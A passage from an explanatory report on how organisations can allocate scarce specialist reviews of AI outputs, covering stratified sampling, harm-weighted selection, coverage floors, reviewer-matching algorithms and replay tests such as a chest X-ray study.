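If 4 of C's 20 outputs are wrong, the chance that four random reviews miss all of them is 16/20 × 15/19 × 14/18 × 13/17, or 38%. This risk is acceptable under Neyman's rule because C has only 4 of the 57 errors, so a mistake about C barely changes the total.

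C also has almost half of the expected harm, so an organisation that wants to estimate harm should multiply N × S by the harm per error. The figures become 196 for A, 120 for B and 160 for C. This would give C about 34 reviews, more than its 20 outputs, so the best plan is to review all of C and split the other 80 reviews between A and B, about 50 to 30. Hedlin notes in *Minimum Variance Stratification of a Finite Population* that many surveys cover a group completely. But C's specialists can read only four outputs, which leaves 96 reviews to split between A and B.

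The table compares these plans. The standard error is roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the truth, assuming random selection within each field. The true totals are 57 errors and 165 units of harm.

| Plan | Reviews in A | Reviews in B | Reviews in C | Standard error, number of errors | Standard error, harm | Harm prevented |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neyman's rule for errors | 86 | 10 | 4 | 22 | 84 | 25.3 |
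| Neyman's rule for harm, if C had enough specialists | 50 | 30 | 20 | 27 | 32 | 97.5 |
| Neyman's rule for harm, with four reviews in C | 60 | 36 | 4 | 25 | 79 | 37.0 |
| Most harm prevented | 16 | 80 | 4 | 49 | 88 | 56.8 |

The sixteen missing reviews in C raise the standard error for harm from 32 to 79, and moving reviews between A and B would not reduce it much. Recruiting specialists for C would improve the estimate as well as prevent harm. Without them, the organisation would have to combine reviews from several weeks. Sixteen weeks of reviews would cut the standard error of average weekly harm to about 20, provided the error rates stay the same.

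Neyman was cautious about the rule. He discussed a survey of Polish workers in which some districts had 60% workers and others 5%. Skipping the 5% districts could leave out as many workers as the other districts contained, and those workers' families could be quite different. He also warned that a wrong guess about how much the groups vary can give a worse result than sampling in proportion to size would. He recommended the proportional split when surveyors don't know in advance what they'll want to measure.

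### Selecting in proportion to harm

Financial auditors have long dealt with a few large items among many small ones. In monetary-unit sampling, they select individual units of money and then audit the items that contain them. For example, an auditor might treat the accounts as a line of euros, start at a random euro among the first seventeen, pick every seventeenth euro after it, and check the invoice each belongs to. A five-euro invoice then has a 5-in-17 chance of selection, and an invoice of seventeen euros or more is certain to be selected.

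*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023) sets out this method for audits of EU spending programmes. Auditors who use it must check every item worth more than the interval between picks and sample the rest. They must also use a higher confidence level when the system that manages the money is less reliable (at least 90% for the least reliable systems and 60% for the most reliable), which means more checks, all else equal.

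The same method works with the harm an output would cause if it were wrong. Each output counts as 1 unit in A, 5 in B and 20 in C, for a total of 1,700. With 100 reviews, the interval is 17 units, so all 20 outputs in C are sure to be selected. The other 80 reviews cover the 1,300 units in A and B, at one per 16.25 units, which gives about 55 to A and 25 to B. This is close to the split of 50 and 30 from Neyman's rule, but it requires no estimate of either field's error rate. Each error found in either A or B then adds 16.25 units to the estimated harm.

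This plan runs into the same shortage in C, but proportional selection is useful within the field too. Suppose ten of C's outputs would each cause 10 units of harm if wrong, the other ten would each cause 30, and 20% of each group are wrong. Triage would assign all four reviews to the more harmful group and prevent 24 units of harm on average, but it would never check the other group. Giving every output an equal chance of review would prevent 16. Selecting outputs in proportion to harm would prevent 20, because on average three reviews would go to the more harmful group and one to the other. The organisation would still be able to estimate the error rate for all of C.

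Unlike an invoice's value, which is recorded, harm usually has to be guessed. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, provided the reviewer can assess the true harm and the analyst uses the actual selection probabilities. An output with a harm score of zero would never be selected, so every output needs a score above zero.

### Small samples and coverage floors

If 5% of a large field's outputs are wrong, the chance that n random reviews find no errors is 0.95ⁿ. This first falls below 5% when n is 59, so it takes 59 reviews that find no errors to rule out a 5% error rate with 95% confidence. *Counting the Bandages* recommends a guideline that approximates this calculation, three divided by the error rate, which *Missing data as data* calls the rule of three.

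Smaller samples rule out much less. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) does this calculation for a different problem, how often an AI system could pass a test item by itself. The upper limit is 45% after 5 trials without a pass, 26% after 10, 14% after 20 and 6% after 50. One pass in 10 trials raises the limit from 26% to 39%.

In C, even if nine of the twenty outputs were wrong, four random reviews would find no errors about 7% of the time, so four clean reviews can't rule out an error rate of 45% at the usual confidence level. At four reviews a week, collecting 59 takes 15 weeks, and by then the AI system may have changed. Even a field with a true error rate of 1% has a 45% chance of failing the test, because a single error in the 59 reviews is enough to fail.

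These numbers support a coverage floor, a minimum number of reviews reserved for each field whatever its rank. The first few reviews are the most informative. Ten clean reviews lower the highest plausible error rate from 100% to 26%, while going from 50 clean reviews to 60 lowers it only from about 6% to 5%. It therefore makes sense to give every field a few random reviews before giving any field many for estimation.

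A floor on reviews per field reduces the total harm prevented. Suppose the organisation uses all its reviews on B and C, then moves ten a week from B to a random audit of A to meet the floor. Each review prevents 0.5 units of harm in B and 0.05 in A, so the move prevents 4.5 fewer units of harm a week.

In return, the organisation can notice if A gets worse. Suppose it investigates whenever at least three of the ten outputs are wrong. It would then investigate in about 1% of weeks at A's usual error rate of 5%, and in 62% of weeks if the rate rose to 30%. Such a rise would add 225 units of harm a week, so finding and fixing it one week sooner could make up for fifty weeks of the floor. Whether the floor is worthwhile depends on how likely such a rise is and how soon users would have complained anyway.

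Higher floors quickly exceed the whole review budget, since reserving 59 reviews a week each for A and B would take 118. The EU regulation sets a much lower minimum for its statistical samples, 30 items overall and three in each randomly sampled group. Three reviews that find no errors cannot rule out an error rate of 63%, so a floor that low mainly ensures that every group contributes something to the overall estimate. Official statisticians also compromise between precision and other goals. *Optimizing a mixed allocation* describes applications at INSEE, the French statistics office, that balance different allocations.

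The minimum number of reviews set for each field should go to randomly chosen outputs. If triage chooses them, the problems it overlooks will also go unreviewed. Tax and safety agencies similarly combine random selection with targeting.

### Learning where reviews are needed

Neyman's rule needs each field's standard deviation, which nobody knows before the reviews begin. An AI checker can also make some fields easier to estimate than others. Prediction-powered inference combines the checker's verdicts on every output with specialists' verdicts on a random sample:

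estimate = checker's average over all outputs + average of (specialist's verdict − checker's verdict) over the reviewed outputs.

Suppose an AI checker marks 10% of field A's outputs as wrong. In a random sample of 50, the checker marks six as wrong (12%), while specialists find that three are wrong (6%). The checker's rate is six percentage points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate for the whole field is 4%.

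This corrects the checker's average bias, but it can add noise if the checker is bad at telling right outputs from wrong ones. A tuned version therefore multiplies the checker's verdicts by a number λ between 0 and 1, where 0 means ignoring the checker. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses the term "rectification difficulty" for the variance that remains in people's verdicts at the best λ. If the checker's verdicts correlate at 0.7 with the specialists', about half of the variance remains, so about half as many reviews give the same precision.

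They use this difficulty in Neyman's rule, which makes the number of reviews for each field proportional to √(importance × difficulty / cost). Setting importance to the square of a field's size times its harm per error gives the harm-weighted rule from the three-field example.

*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) presents a method that estimates each task's difficulty while spending the budget. It first collects three human answers for each task and uses them to make an initial estimate. It then raises the estimates for tasks with few answers, because the first few can make a task look easier than it is. It assigns the next answer to the task where it should reduce the weighted error most per unit of cost, and updates the estimates after every answer.

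In a simulation with 100 tasks and 2,000 answers, the method's expected error was 3.4% higher than it would have been with perfect knowledge of how difficult each task was, compared with 36.4% higher for an even split. The gains were much smaller on a real survey with 68 questions and over 2,000 respondents, where the method needed at most 4.5% fewer answers than an even split to reach the same accuracy. With fewer than about 1,650 answers in total, or 24 per question, the even split was more accurate.

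The reason is that some questions had only two possible answers. If the first few people happened to agree, the question looked easy, and the method collected fewer answers while its estimate was still wrong. Fields with few specialists can have the same problem, and Field C would have it badly. After four clean reviews, its estimated standard deviation is zero, so a simple version of Neyman's rule would stop reviewing it. Raising the estimates for fields with few reviews helps, as does a coverage floor.

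Ye and Yoganarasimhan describe a way to start without any new human answers. They trained a model on past surveys to predict a new question's difficulty from its wording and answer options. Their method lowered the mean squared error by 11.4% on one survey and 10.5% on another, compared with splitting people evenly across questions without AI. Most of the improvement came from changing how many people answered each question. A bad prediction makes the estimates less precise but doesn't bias them, so an organisation could use data from its older fields to guess how many reviews a new one needs.

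These results come from surveys, in which almost anyone can answer and one more answer is easy to buy. The methods can identify a field that needs more reviews, but they don't increase the number of specialists available to do them.

### What more AI runs cannot replace

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, prove a limit on how far an organisation can make up for scarce specialists by running its AI system and AI checker more times. They consider an organisation that wants to release AI answers without review while keeping their error rate below a tolerance α. The quality margin Δ is how far the true error rate lies below α. To guarantee both quality and a target level of automation, the number of expert evaluations must, in the worst case, grow at least in proportion to 1/Δ², however many times the AI runs.

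The proof compares two situations in which the AI gives the same answers and the checker passes all of them. The share of wrong answers is just below α − Δ in one situation and just above α in the other. More AI runs can't distinguish them, because only the experts' verdicts differ. Remembering which answers the experts approved doesn't help either, since those answers cover only a tiny fraction of all future tasks.

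With a tolerated error rate of 5% and a 5% chance of failure on each guarantee, the inequality requires about 540 expert evaluations if the true error rate is 3%. If the true rate is 4%, it requires about 2,350, because halving the gap between the true and tolerated rates roughly quadruples the number of evaluations needed. A field whose specialists can do four reviews a week would need more than eleven years to complete 2,350.

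This worst-case result shows that such situations exist, but a field with a trustworthy checker, such as Lean's kernel, can do much better.

Where no such checker exists, expert evaluations can save a lot of later work. Cho and Sun tested their own method on questions about financial reports, with a 5% error tolerance. As expert evaluations accumulated, the share of answers released without review rose from 2.5% to 24.2%, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules based on consistently high checker scores either exceeded the tolerance or released at most 1.3% of answers.

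## Matching outputs to the few people qualified to judge them

Once an organisation has decided how many reviews each field gets, it has to decide who does them. Most methods for this come from large academic conferences, which have to match reviewers to thousands of papers at a time. These methods start from affinity scores, which estimate how well each reviewer's expertise fits each output.

### The assignment problem

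Let S(p, r) be the affinity of reviewer r for output p, and let x(p, r) be 1 if r reviews p and 0 otherwise. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment*, describe the standard approach, which is to choose the assignments that make

total affinity = sum of S(p, r) × x(p, r) over all pairs

as large as possible, subject to three limits:

- Each output gets exactly the number of reviews it needs.
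- No reviewer gets more outputs than they can handle.
- x(p, r) is 0 wherever the reviewer has a conflict of interest, such as having written the paper.

This is a linear programme: the goal and the limits are all weighted sums, and computers solve such problems quickly. Linear programmes can have fractional solutions, such as giving 0.6 of a reviewer to one output and 0.4 to another, but the limits here have a property called total unimodularity, which guarantees that some best solution uses only whole assignments. Cui and colleagues' own method, which also discourages collusion between reviewers, handles more than 20,000 papers and 20,000 reviewers in under 20 minutes.

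### Where affinity scores come from

Most systems compare the text of a submission with each reviewer's publications. The Toronto Paper Matching System, widely used by conferences, does this by topic, according to *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences* (2022). In simplified form, if an output is 70% algebra and 30% cryptography, a reviewer whose papers are 60% algebra and 10% cryptography scores 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45. Newer systems use a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers and measure how similar the lists are, as *What Factors Should Paper-Reviewer Assignments Rely On?* (2022) explains.

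Conferences usually add two other signals. Submitters and reviewers choose subject areas from a list, and reviewers bid by saying which submissions they would like to review. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017) gives the formula that one large AI conference used:

score = bid × (text similarity + subject match).

The two terms in brackets run from 0 to 1, and the bid runs from 0.25 to 1.

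Under this formula, a reviewer's interest in an output can outweigh their expertise. A specialist with a text similarity of 0.9 and a subject match of 0.8, but the lowest bid score because the output looks tedious, scores 0.25 × 1.7, or about 0.43. An eager generalist with 0.3 on both measures and a bid score of 1 scores 0.6 and ranks higher. Conferences have some reason to count bids, since an unwilling reviewer may refuse or do a poor job. But in a field with few specialists, it would be safer to use bids only to choose among qualified people.

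*Into the Unknown* (2023) points out that any of these signals can be missing or inaccurate. An inaccurate score does harm only if it changes who reviews what, so *A Framework for Optimizing Paper Matching* (2012) treats good matching as the main goal, rather than accurate prediction of expertise.

### How the best total can abandon an output

Consider two reviewers who can each do one review, and two outputs that each need one.

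| | Popular output | Niche output |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reviewer 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Reviewer 2 | 0.3 | 0 |

Sending reviewer 1 to the popular output gives a total of 0.9 + 0 = 0.9. Sending reviewer 1 to the niche output gives 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Maximising the total therefore means choosing the first plan, which leaves the niche output with someone who knows nothing about it. The second plan lowers total affinity by 0.1 but gives every output a reviewer with an affinity of at least 0.3. Both plans give every output one review, so a manager who only counted reviews wouldn't notice the difference.

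The first plan prevents more harm if affinity equals the chance of catching an error and the two outputs carry the same risk. The standard programme can go wrong when the risks differ, because it gives every output the same weight. If the niche output carries w times the risk of the popular one, the second plan prevents more harm whenever 0.5w + 0.3 > 0.9, or w > 1.2. An organisation that trusts its risk estimates can therefore multiply each affinity by the output's risk and maximise the total. The fairness rules below are more useful when the organisation doesn't trust its estimates, which is likely in a field that specialists have hardly reviewed.

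### Helping the worst-off output first

*PeerReview4All* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2018) presents an algorithm for assigning reviewers to papers. It scores each paper by adding up its reviewers' affinities, and aims to make the lowest score as high as possible. Finding the best assignment is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast on every large case, so the algorithm approximates it.

If each paper needs three reviews, the algorithm first looks for one strong reviewer per paper. It allows pairings from the highest affinity down, stopping as soon as every paper can have a reviewer without overloading anyone. It fills the other two places in the same way. It then tries starting with two strong reviewers per paper, and then with three, and keeps whichever version gives the lowest-scoring paper the highest score. Finally, it fixes that paper's reviewers and repeats the process for the remaining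 papers. Starting with one strong reviewer helps when a field has enough specialists to give each paper one but not three.

The algorithm guarantees that the lowest score is at least 1/λ of the best possible, where λ is the number of reviews per paper. With three reviews that is only a third, but with one review the algorithm finds the exact optimum. It usually does better than the guarantee. On affinities reconstructed for the 2018 ICLR conference, the lowest score was at least 98% of the best possible. This was 25% higher than the lowest score under the matching with the highest total, and the average score was only 2% lower.

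A simulation by Stelmakh and colleagues shows why giving non-mainstream papers better reviewers can reduce total affinity only slightly. It had 80 conventional papers, 20 non-mainstream ones and 100 reviewers, 20 of them weak. Maximising total affinity gave the non-mainstream papers only weak reviewers, with affinities of 0.15. PeerReview4All gave them reviewers with affinities of 0.5, and total affinity fell only from 300 to 296. The weak reviewers were more useful on conventional papers, so moving them there made up for most of the loss from moving stronger reviewers away.

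To check whether better affinity scores lead to better verdicts, Stelmakh and colleagues also ran a test with known answers. They asked crowdworkers to identify national flags and estimated each worker's affinity from other flags in the same region. With three workers per flag and a majority vote, 39.4% of answers were wrong under random assignment, 11.3% under the highest-total matching and 10.5% under PeerReview4All. Using affinities therefore mattered far more than which of the two methods was used. Stelmakh and colleagues expect a larger difference between the methods in peer review, where expertise varies more between topics, but they didn't test that in this experiment.

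Prioritizing the worst-off output can also waste a specialist. Suppose reviewer 1 has an affinity of 0.6 for output X and 0.05 for output Y, and reviewer 2 has affinities of 0.1 and 0. The rule assigns reviewer 1 to Y and reviewer 2 to X, for a total of 0.15 instead of 0.6, although a reviewer with an affinity of 0.05 is unlikely to catch anything. One solution is to set every affinity below a usable level to zero before matching. Y then scores zero under either plan, so the next step is to maximize the score for X, which assigns it reviewer 1.

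### Requiring a minimum

A simpler idea is to forbid any pairing below a minimum affinity, but this often leaves no valid matching. In the example with a popular and a niche output, a minimum of 0.4 would rule out reviewer 2 for both, and reviewer 1 can review only one. *Paper Matching with Local Fairness Constraints* (Kobren, Saha and McCallum, 2019) instead requires the combined affinity of each paper's reviewers to reach a threshold T, and maximises total affinity subject to that. Any T above 0 and up to 0.3 would assign reviewer 1 to the niche output. No matching gives both outputs more than 0.3, so a higher T would again leave no valid matching.

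This problem is NP-hard too, and Kobren and colleagues give two approximations. FairIR first allows fractional assignments, then fixes those that come out whole, drops a few limits and solves again until no fractions remain. If the original problem has a fractional solution, FairIR's total is at least as high as that of the best matching that meets every limit, and no reviewer's load is off by more than one paper. But a paper's score can fall short of T by as much as the highest affinity in the data. If the highest affinity is 1 and T is 0.8, a niche paper could score zero without violating the guarantee. FairFlow starts from the highest-total matching and repeatedly moves reviewers from well-served papers to badly served ones. It is faster but guarantees no minimum score.

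Kobren and colleagues also found that sharing work evenly can worsen the matches between papers and reviewers. At a medical imaging conference with 118 papers and 177 reviewers, requiring everyone to do at least two reviews meant that everyone did exactly two. Under the highest-total matching, the average paper's score fell from 1.71 to 1.27, and the lowest fell from 0.90 to 0. FairIR could raise that lowest score only to 0.35. An equal workload limits how much the best-matched people can do and gives the rest of their work to others.

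### Envy between papers

Payan and Zick (2021), in *I Will Have Order! Optimizing Orders for Fair Reviewer Assignment*, define fairness in terms of envy. One paper "envies" another if the other's reviewers would give it a higher score than its own reviewers do. Envy cannot always be eliminated, since two papers may need the same reviewer. Payan and Zick therefore allow envy that would disappear if the other paper lost one reviewer.

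The algorithm assigns each paper in turn the best available reviewer, blocking any choice that would create too much envy. The order of turns affects the total score. Suppose paper i scores 5 with either of two reviewers, while paper j scores 10 with the first and 0 with the second. If i goes first, it may get the first reviewer, leaving a total of 5, but if j goes first, the total is 15. The algorithm builds the order one paper at a time, adding whichever paper raises the total most. It always meets the envy standard, but it may stop before every paper has all its reviewers.

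Payan and Zick compared the methods on data from the 2017 CVPR computer vision conference, which had 2,623 papers and 1,373 reviewers. Each paper needed three reviews, so the highest possible score was 3.

| Method | Average score | Lowest score | Pairs with too much envy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest total | 2.08 | 0 | 473,545 |
| FairIR | 2.05 | 0.27 | 35,262 |
| PeerReview4All (first round only) | 1.96 | 0.77 | 82 |
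| Payan and Zick's turn-taking | 1.82 | 0 | 0 |
| FairFlow | 1.67 | 0.77 | 8,813 |

PeerReview4All looks best here for protecting niche work. It lowered the average score by 6% but raised the lowest score from 0 to 0.77, and gave the worst-served tenth of papers the highest average among the fair methods. Its main drawback was running time, which was 54 minutes in Kobren and colleagues' tests, compared with 47 seconds for the method that maximizes the total score. Turn-taking eliminated excessive envy but left three papers with a score of zero. To help those three, Payan and Zick suggest letting a few reviewers take more papers or tolerating some envy.

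The envy standard is also useless when each output gets only one review. Removing the other output's only reviewer leaves nothing to envy, so every matching passes, including the one that gives the niche output an unqualified reviewer.

### Fairness to research communities

A conference may also treat a whole community badly by sending its papers to outsiders. In *Group Fairness in Peer Review*, Aziz, Micha and Shah (2024) look for assignments in which no group of authors could all get better reviewers by withdrawing and reviewing one another's papers under the same limits. Economists call this property the core.

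The CoBRA algorithm needs only each author's ranking of possible reviewers. Suppose author 1 would most like author 2 as a reviewer, author 2 would most like author 3, and author 3 would most like author 1. CoBRA makes all three assignments and looks for the next such cycle. At the end it rearranges a few assignments so that every paper has enough reviewers. The result is provably in the core if each paper has a single author and each author offers at least as many reviews as their own papers need.

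Aziz and colleagues tested this on samples of 100 papers from three conferences. The highest-total matching and PeerReview4All each gave some group a reason to leave in at least 90% of samples. The incentive was sometimes small. At ICLR 2018, members of such a group could typically improve their reviewers' scores by 5% to 9%. CoBRA removed the incentive, but its average paper scores were 10% to 22% below those of the highest-total matching. On the CVPR 2018 data, CoBRA's lowest-scoring paper averaged 0.004, compared with 0.099 under PeerReview4All.

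This guarantee is weakest for the smallest fields. Nobody can review their own paper, so if each paper needs three reviews, a group needs at least four people before it could leave, and a field with three specialists gets no protection. The core also assumes that the people who submit work review in return, which isn't true of an organisation whose AI system produces the outputs.

### When there is nobody to match

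If reviewer 1 has a conflict of interest because they helped produce the niche output, the only remaining reviewer scores 0, and every method above will give the output a score of 0. It becomes an orphan output, which means that no suitable reviewer has volunteered or been assigned. Similarly, better matching could change which sixteen of field C's outputs go without a specialist each week, but not how many.

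Before matching, it is useful to record the highest affinity for each output among people without a conflict of interest. If that figure is high but the assigned reviewer's affinity is low, a different matching might help. If it is low, the organisation needs more qualified people.

Asking existing specialists to work faster is risky. Naito cites evidence that when promotion leaves patent examiners with less time per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less often valid. Hiring and training increase capacity, but slowly.

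Training also depends on who gets the work. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) simulates a reviewer who starts with a 40% chance of correcting an error. Each review has a one-in-four chance of raising this to 65%, and later from 65% to 90%, so reaching 90% takes eight reviews on average. In field C, that improvement would raise the value of one review from 1.6 units to 3.6. Learning to judge research-level proofs surely takes longer than eight reviews, but always choosing the best reviewer would keep anyone else from learning. Trainees could practise on the sixteen outputs in C that would otherwise go unread, although a specialist would have to check some of their verdicts.

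Borrowing reviewers from neighbouring fields is quicker. *AI4Research* (2025), a survey of AI in science, describes methods that form multidisciplinary teams for interdisciplinary papers. Splitting up the review may also help. Tan and colleagues divide peer review into ten aspects, such as evidence, originality and clarity. For the hospital's encryption proof, a cryptographer could check that the theorem implies the scheme is secure, and an algebraist could check the standard steps. One of the five specialists would then need to read only the difficult steps.

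Adding up affinities can make a team of weakly matched reviewers look better than it is. Three reviewers with affinities of 0.3 have the same total as one with 0.9. If affinity is the chance of catching an error, the one reviewer would catch 90% of errors. The three together would catch 66% if they miss errors independently, and only 30% if they all miss the same ones.

AI reviewers often raise the same issues as one another. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Because of this overlap, three AI reviewers together raised only 3.1 distinct issues per paper, compared with 11.5 for three people. Panels of one person and two AI reviewers produced 3.5 distinct points per paper that the scientists rated favourably on every criterion, compared with 1.8 for all-AI panels. Newer models may overlap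 less, and a count of issues doesn't show whether a panel would find a fatal gap in a proof. Still, these results favour spreading three specialists over three outputs, with AI reviewers alongside each, instead of putting all three on one.

### Reserving the rare specialist

A specialist who is better than everyone else at everything can still do only some of the work. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that the best policy gives each case to the reviewer with the highest value of

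expected accuracy − λ,

where λ is a price on that reviewer's time, higher for people in greater demand. With two reviewers, the stronger one should get the cases where their advantage is largest.

Suppose a specialist judges 95% of routine outputs and 60% of niche ones correctly, while a generalist manages 85% and 5%. The specialist is more accurate on routine outputs than on niche ones, but outperforms the generalist by only 10 percentage points on routine outputs, compared with 55 on niche ones. If an organisation uses the specialist only when the gain in accuracy exceeds a threshold between 10 and 55 points, the specialist will review only the niche outputs. To account for risk as well, the organisation could multiply each accuracy by the harm at stake.

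Cui and colleagues describe a two-stage procedure that guarantees every paper an experienced reviewer by matching senior reviewers first and then filling the remaining places with junior ones. An organisation could likewise assign its specialists first, starting with the outputs that only they can judge, and then fill the remaining places with generalists.

If niche outputs arrive only occasionally, reserving a specialist for them may mean leaving some of that specialist's time free. For example, a specialist might be able to review outputs in field B, where a review is worth 0.4 units, or in a rarer field like C, where it is worth 3.2. Keeping one review slot open for the rarer field is worthwhile if the chance that an output will need it is greater than one in eight. If the alternative is a review in field A, worth 0.04 units, the chance only has to exceed one in eighty.

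Some conferences assign reviewers partly at random to prevent collusion, which can separate an output from the reviewer reserved for it. Xu, Fang and colleagues report that NeurIPS kept 98% of its matching quality with a randomised method. But if the chance of assigning any reviewer to a given output is capped at 90%, an output with only one qualified reviewer will miss that person at least 10% of the time, so such outputs should be exempt from randomisation.

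### Learning who is good at what

In a new field, an organisation may not know which of its reviewers are good. Wu and colleagues propose learning this as the reviewers work. Their system estimates how likely each reviewer, human or AI, is to be right on a case with given features. It subtracts a penalty for overuse, assigns the case to the reviewer with the highest score, and updates its estimate for that reviewer once the right answer is known.

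The penalty is η × Q, where η sets its strength and Q is a running count of how far the reviewer is over their target share of cases, α. After each case,

new Q = old Q + (1 if the reviewer got the case, otherwise 0) − α,

with any negative result set to zero. In the experiments η was 0.5. For a specialist with a target of 10%, each case they receive raises the penalty by 0.45, and each case that goes to someone else lowers it by 0.05. Soon after one assignment, they will therefore get another only if their estimated advantage is large. A higher η keeps workloads closer to their targets at some cost in accuracy.

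The targets also help the system learn, because every reviewer keeps getting some cases. In the experiments, choosing the reviewer who currently looked best worked about as well as Thompson sampling, a method that adds deliberate exploration.

One test used two AI classifiers, each trained on tissue images from a different hospital, to judge 2,000 images from a third hospital. With the work split equally between the classifiers, the learned assignments had an error rate of about 23%. An optimistic benchmark that learned from all the answers in advance and had no workload limits had an error rate of 16%. Across all the datasets, including one that paired a human annotator with a neural network, learned assignment beat random assignment with the same workloads.

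These tests were much easier than specialist review. The system received the right answer immediately after each case, whereas checking a verdict on a new proof may take a second specialist. The tissue-image test also had far more cases than field C's specialists could review. The system also has to fill its target shares, so if few niche outputs arrived, it would give the specialist routine work instead of keeping time free.

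The method is therefore better suited to large fields where the truth emerges anyway, as when a later biopsy confirms or refutes a diagnosis. In a small field, an organisation could test reviewers on outputs with known errors, but the resulting estimate would be rough. A reviewer who catches eight out of ten planted errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%, and ten such tests would use up two and a half weeks of field C's specialist reviews.

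## Tests of review rules on recorded data

Researchers can test a rule for allocating reviews by applying it to old outputs whose right answers they already know. They use the rule to select outputs for review and count the errors it would have missed. If specialists' verdicts on those outputs are also on record, researchers can reveal only the verdicts for the selected outputs and see how the decisions would have turned out. These tests require no new work from specialists and let researchers compare many rules on the same cases.

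### Ranking by risk and by review value

Park and colleagues tested their review-value score, which multiplies the chance that an answer is wrong by the severity of the error and by how easily a reviewer could correct it. They produced 720 answers about 120 facts from public collections of financial reports and scientific claims. Half of the answers were correct, and half contained a planted error. Each rule could send 144 answers (20%) to review.

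With 360 wrong answers and 144 reviews, any rule must leave at least 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed. Ranking by risk left 60.5% and ranking by review value left 60.0%, so both rules used nearly all their reviews on wrong answers. But they selected different ones. About 43 of the wrong answers selected by risk had a correction that could be derived mechanically from the source data, compared with 102 of those selected by review value. If an error counts as removed only when it is reviewed and has such a correction, the risk ranking left 88.1% of wrong answers exposed and the review-value ranking left 71.6%. Random review would have left 91.1% exposed.

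The review-value ranking treated the five types of error very differently:

| Planted error | Wrong answers | Share left unreviewed | Answers with a mechanical correction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Changed number | 60 | 7% | 60 |
| Reversed direction | 60 | 50% | 60 |
| Wrong conclusion | 120 | 63% | 0 |
| Unsupported addition | 60 | 78% | 32 |
| Overstated scope | 60 | 100% | 0 |

All sixty answers that stretched a claim beyond its evidence went unreviewed. This didn't hurt the score, because the measure gives no credit for catching an overstated claim, even if the reviewer then withdraws the answer. The two rules are practically tied if every caught error counts equally, but the review-value ranking did worse when errors are weighted by assumed severity. It left 67% of the total severity unreviewed, compared with 55% for the risk ranking.

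The experiment therefore shows that a rule favouring easily corrected errors will find more of them, but not that users would be better off. The rule could even divert specialists from serious errors that have no simple correction, such as a gap in the hospital's encryption proof.

The result also depends on planted errors and on the correctability scores that Park and colleagues assumed. When they raised both components of those scores by 0.2, the review-value ranking lost its advantage (88.8% still exposed, compared with 88.1% for the risk ranking). When they randomly moved the components up or down by as much as 0.3, it still did better in 84% of trials. Rewording the answers to remove telltale phrases cut its advantage from 16.5 percentage points to 7.7. The planted errors were fairly easy to detect. In a version where only 5% of answers were wrong, reviewing a fifth of the answers caught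 about 84% of the errors under either ranking.

### Chest X-rays under three sets of stakes

Shah and colleagues used real judgments from five radiologists, who had each read the same 500 chest X-rays for five conditions, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, giving 25 radiologist-condition pairs. An AI classifier estimated the probability of each condition. For each pair, the majority view of the other four radiologists counted as the right answer.

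The replay starts with the decision that the classifier's probability supports. A rule then selects between 5% and 50% of the images, and the radiologist's recorded reading can change the decision on those. The rule from Shah and colleagues predicts how the radiologist is likely to respond to an image, how that response would change the probability of disease, and how much any resulting change of decision would be worth. They compared it with two simpler rules. One picks the images with probabilities nearest 50%, where the classifier is most uncertain. The other picks the images with probabilities nearest the threshold at which the decision would change, and that threshold depends on the stakes.

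The table shows the average gain per image, compared with no review, when radiologists read 20% of the images. A correct decision is worth 1 unit, or 5 where the stakes are five times as high.

| Stakes | Predicted value of review | Nearest the threshold | Most uncertain | Random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sick and healthy patients matter equally | 0.1638 | 0.1438 | 0.1438 | 0.0761 |
| Treating the sick matters five times as much | 0.1914 | 0.1889 | 0.1486 | 0.1089 |
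| Sparing the healthy matters five times as much | 0.0025 | 0.0029 | 0.0000 | 0.0006 |

With equal stakes, predicting the value of review gained 14% more than picking the most uncertain images, and did better for 22 of the 25 pairs. When treating the sick mattered more, predicting the value of review beat picking the most uncertain images by 29%, but picking images near the threshold did almost as well, and slightly better at a budget of 50%. When sparing the healthy mattered more, there was almost nothing to gain from review. In 18 of the 25 pairs, the estimates implied that no reading would change any decision, so a hospital with those stakes would do better to use its radiologists elsewhere.

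A threshold rule is therefore a good starting point, but it isn't always enough. Shah and colleagues repeated the test with six versions of the classifier and three more radiologists. When treating the sick mattered more, predicting the value of review gained 0.156 units at a 20% budget, and the threshold rule gained 0.125.

Getting the stakes right mattered more than choosing between these two rules. Shah and colleagues also ranked images as if the stakes were equal when treating the sick actually mattered five times as much. At a 20% budget, this ranking gained about 0.125 units, not much better than random selection, while the ranking with the correct stakes gained 0.191. At a 50% budget, it gained about 0.21, less than the 0.27 from random selection. At budgets up to 20%, the two rankings selected none of the same images.

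The more elaborate rule also needs much more data about reviewers. For each pair, it learned from about 280 images with a known answer and a reading by the same radiologist. Field C's specialists would take 70 weeks to review that many outputs, even if they all behaved alike. The threshold rule needs reliable probabilities and an estimate of the stakes, but no record of how individual reviewers behave.

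### Sharing cases among analysts with limited time

The X-ray replay limits the total number of reviews but doesn't involve choosing among reviewers. Alves, Leitão and colleagues studied that choice in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024). They used artificial bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, modelled on real ones. An AI system flagged suspicious applications, then a second program divided them among nine simulated fraud analysts and an AI classifier, each with a limited workload.

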